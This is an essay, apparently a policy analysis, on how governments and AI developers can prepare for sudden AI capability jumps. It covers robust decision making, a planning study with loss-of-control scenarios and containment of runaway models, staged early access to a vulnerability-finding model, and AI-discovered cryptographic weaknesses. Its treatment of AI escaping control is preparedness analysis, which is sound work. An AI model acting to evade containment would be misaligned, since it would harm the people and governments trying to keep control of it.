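*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method developed at RAND for finding a plan that does acceptably in many futures, even if another would do better in the likeliest one. Analysts start with a plan and run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, without deciding which are likeliest. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. Planners usually start instead by deciding what will probably happen, then choose the best plan for it.

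In 2005, a water agency in Southern California planned to meet growing demand with more groundwater and recycled water, but it didn't account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. This happened when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and the climate affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future.

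The agency could reduce this risk without knowing how likely that combination was. If it kept the same plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted when the gap passed a set size, the number of expensive futures dropped to about 30.

The method can also expose an assumption that nobody has questioned. Two US government bodies had concluded that a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, on the assumption that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay.

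The welfare tribunal could apply the same approach to its four possible caseloads. Suppose it hires enough judges to decide 2,000 appeals a month. It also writes emergency rules that let them decide simple cases on paper, which raises the total to 10,000. The rules take effect only when the backlog passes a set size. The table compares this plan with two others.

| Appeals a month | Judges for 1,000 | Judges for 9,500 | Judges for 2,000, plus emergency rules |
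|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Enough | Room for 8,500 more | Room for 1,000 more |
| 2,000 | 1,000 unheard | Room for 7,500 more | Enough |
| 5,000 | 4,000 unheard | Room for 4,500 more | Enough |
| 30,000 | 29,000 unheard | 20,500 unheard | 20,000 unheard |

The plan with emergency rules needs about a fifth as many judges as the plan for 9,500 appeals, and it does slightly better in the worst future. It would still leave 20,000 appeals a month unheard in that future, so the tribunal might also want the power to pay claimants provisionally while they wait. Paper decisions may be less fair, and the tribunal should test this in a trial before it needs them.

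### What a government would need to be able to do

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that efforts to control what AI models can do need a complement, and defines resilience as society's capacity to adapt. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to work out what that capacity would consist of.

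They think ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top, leaves governments badly prepared for AI. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

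Mengesha and colleagues borrow an approach from defence planning, where officials ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises. The researchers list 65 of these response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. One is containing the deployment of a model, which means cutting off a system that people are already using.

They then wrote just under 30 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. To avoid choosing only familiar dangers, they set three either-or questions for each group and looked for scenarios to cover all eight combinations of answers. For cyber threats, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. American planners had been less systematic in the 2000s, when 12 of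 their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

For each scenario, the researchers asked whether a response capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm using it would do. A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers. It might favour "no-regret" measures, which help at least somewhat in many scenarios and have no severe side effects, or it might consider only the worst scenarios.

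So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, and they did the rating themselves, so the numbers mainly illustrate the method. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. Governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but hardly any institution has experience of containing a runaway AI.

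Getting institutions to act quickly and working jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Good coordination is useful nearly everywhere but rarely ends a crisis by itself, so the order changed when the researchers counted only measures that could decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

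Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time. A half-finished programme might therefore be nearly useless in those scenarios. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so partial preparation would be more useful there.

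Mengesha and colleagues recommend first naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking whom it could call at AI companies and foreign regulators. Exercises can show whether these arrangements work. According to Rich Girven, a RAND team ran 52 two-hour simulations of AI crises in about a year, with policymakers and industry leaders among the players, and recorded where the players hesitated.

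The method can reveal gaps in planning only for the kinds of crisis that somebody included. Thirty thousand honest appeals to a tribunal don't fit any of the four groups, so a ministry could follow the study carefully and still have no plan for them.

### Project Glasswing

A developer that discovers an unexpected capability can give defenders time by letting them use the model first. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was about four months ahead of the company's earlier trend. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld the model from public release and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. US financial authorities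 met the heads of banks about the model, and this kind of coordination ranked highly in the planning study.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, it combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. The maintainers had repaired all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

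For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. Anyone can later use the hash to check that the company's account hasn't changed, but attackers can't work out the flaw from it.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and began to shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them. In October, it replaced the scheme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

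Other companies now do something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### How long defenders have

Restricting access to a capability can only delay its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that matching any fixed level of performance rapidly gets cheaper, even though the best model costs more to build each year. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop in a couple of years. Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences.

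The lag between the leading private models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives one estimate of the buffer. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December, Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general benchmarks. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards.

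A buffer of three to twelve months is useful, since even three months' notice considerably reduced the damage in the worked example of the adaptation gap. But it is short for a hospital that takes years to replace a computer system. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

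Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait longer before releasing open versions, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start work before any model has them. The second doesn't help with a real surprise, because nobody forecast it.

Sometimes there may be no buffer. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly turn models that people have already downloaded into much better hackers. Nobody could then give defenders early access, because attackers would already have the models.

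### The cryptography announcement

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries were dangerous in themselves, and the companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also didn't say exactly when they had made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the available warning time had already passed.

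Most people hadn't predicted this danger, but a defence already existed. Governments and companies had been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which engineers designed to withstand future quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics, and the companies said that the new weaknesses don't affect the main US standards for it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

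The timing was partly luck. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the weaknesses had been found ten years earlier, far fewer organisations would have had anything to switch to.

The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Anthropic could publish the attack openly because no working product used HAWK. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the measure of readiness is agility rather than faith in one algorithm. An agile organisation can replace any algorithm quickly, so it doesn't have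 to predict which one will fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice in *Cryptographic agility* (2026).

Switching takes time even when a replacement is available. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Its officials saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

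### Objections to early access for a few

Staged access gives considerable power to whoever chooses the first users. In Project Glasswing, a private company made that choice, and all 11 of its launch partners were American. A small hospital could be just as exposed to attack, but it had to wait for its suppliers to repair their software. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that knowledge of where cryptography fails is increasingly held only by two companies and the officials they consult. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such large security projects. That would address part of the problem, if governments and rival companies could agree on who should control the body.

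Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is still reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers immediately. Once the flaws are repaired, it is harder to justify keeping the general findings secret or continuing to give a few companies an advantage over their competitors.

Slow repairs are a practical problem. After a supplier fixes a flaw, every customer still has to install the new version, and attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong with the old one. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

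The approach also suits cybersecurity better than biology. Engineers can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. Letting trusted laboratories use a model that can design viruses wouldn't make anyone immune. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many strains. These would be useful during an adaptation buffer, but most take longer than a year and don't require the new model, so governments have little reason to wait for a buffer before starting.

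Staged access would let the tribunal see the new model six months before claimants did, giving it time to simplify its forms and recruit judges. But claimants with a fair case would go without the model's help for those six months, and some would lose appeals they could have won.

### Which measures to pay for first

Suppose a measure costs *c* a year and would save *S* if a jump came. If the chance of a jump in any year is *p*, the measure is worth paying for when

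*p* × *S* > *c*

Suppose the tribunal's emergency rules cost £50,000 a year to maintain and would save £5 million in a jump. They are worthwhile if the chance of a jump in a given year is above 1%. If extra judges cost £5 million a year and would save £20 million, the chance must be above 25%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 5% and 20% could therefore agree to pay for the rules and not for the judges. The table ranks the main measures this way, best value first. The order is a judgement, since nobody has reliable figures for most of the costs or savings.

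| Measure | Cost if no jump comes | What it saves if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institutions, contact lists, exercises and emergency rules | Very small | Days or weeks of confusion in almost any crisis |
| Software that is up to date and easy to change | Moderate, but it also prevents ordinary failures | A lot in a cyberattack, little in a pandemic |
| Giving defenders a new model some months early | Everyone else waits, and the developer gains power | A lot where repairs are quick |
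| Spare staff, stockpiles and broad vaccines | Large every year | A lot where people can't repair the weakness quickly |
| Permanent limits on who can have capable models | Very large, and rising | Less each year, as equivalent models get cheaper |

A government could start on the first row without settling any argument about AI timelines. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions of this sort.

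Permanent limits come last because they would have to become more intrusive as dangerous models became able to run on more ordinary hardware. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. An AI model that can run on a laptop requires no comparably scarce input.

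The ability to contain an AI system is difficult to rank. In the pilot study, the only response capabilities needed for existential scenarios but not for lesser catastrophes were ways of containing computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure. If containment could prevent extinction, *S* is so large that even a tiny chance of needing it would justify the expense. The risk of abuse may be a bigger drawback than the expense, since a government that can switch off AI systems in an emergency can also switch off the ones its opponents use. A law could require a court to approve any shutdown lasting more than 48 hours, but that might be too late if the shutdown came in the last two days of an election campaign.
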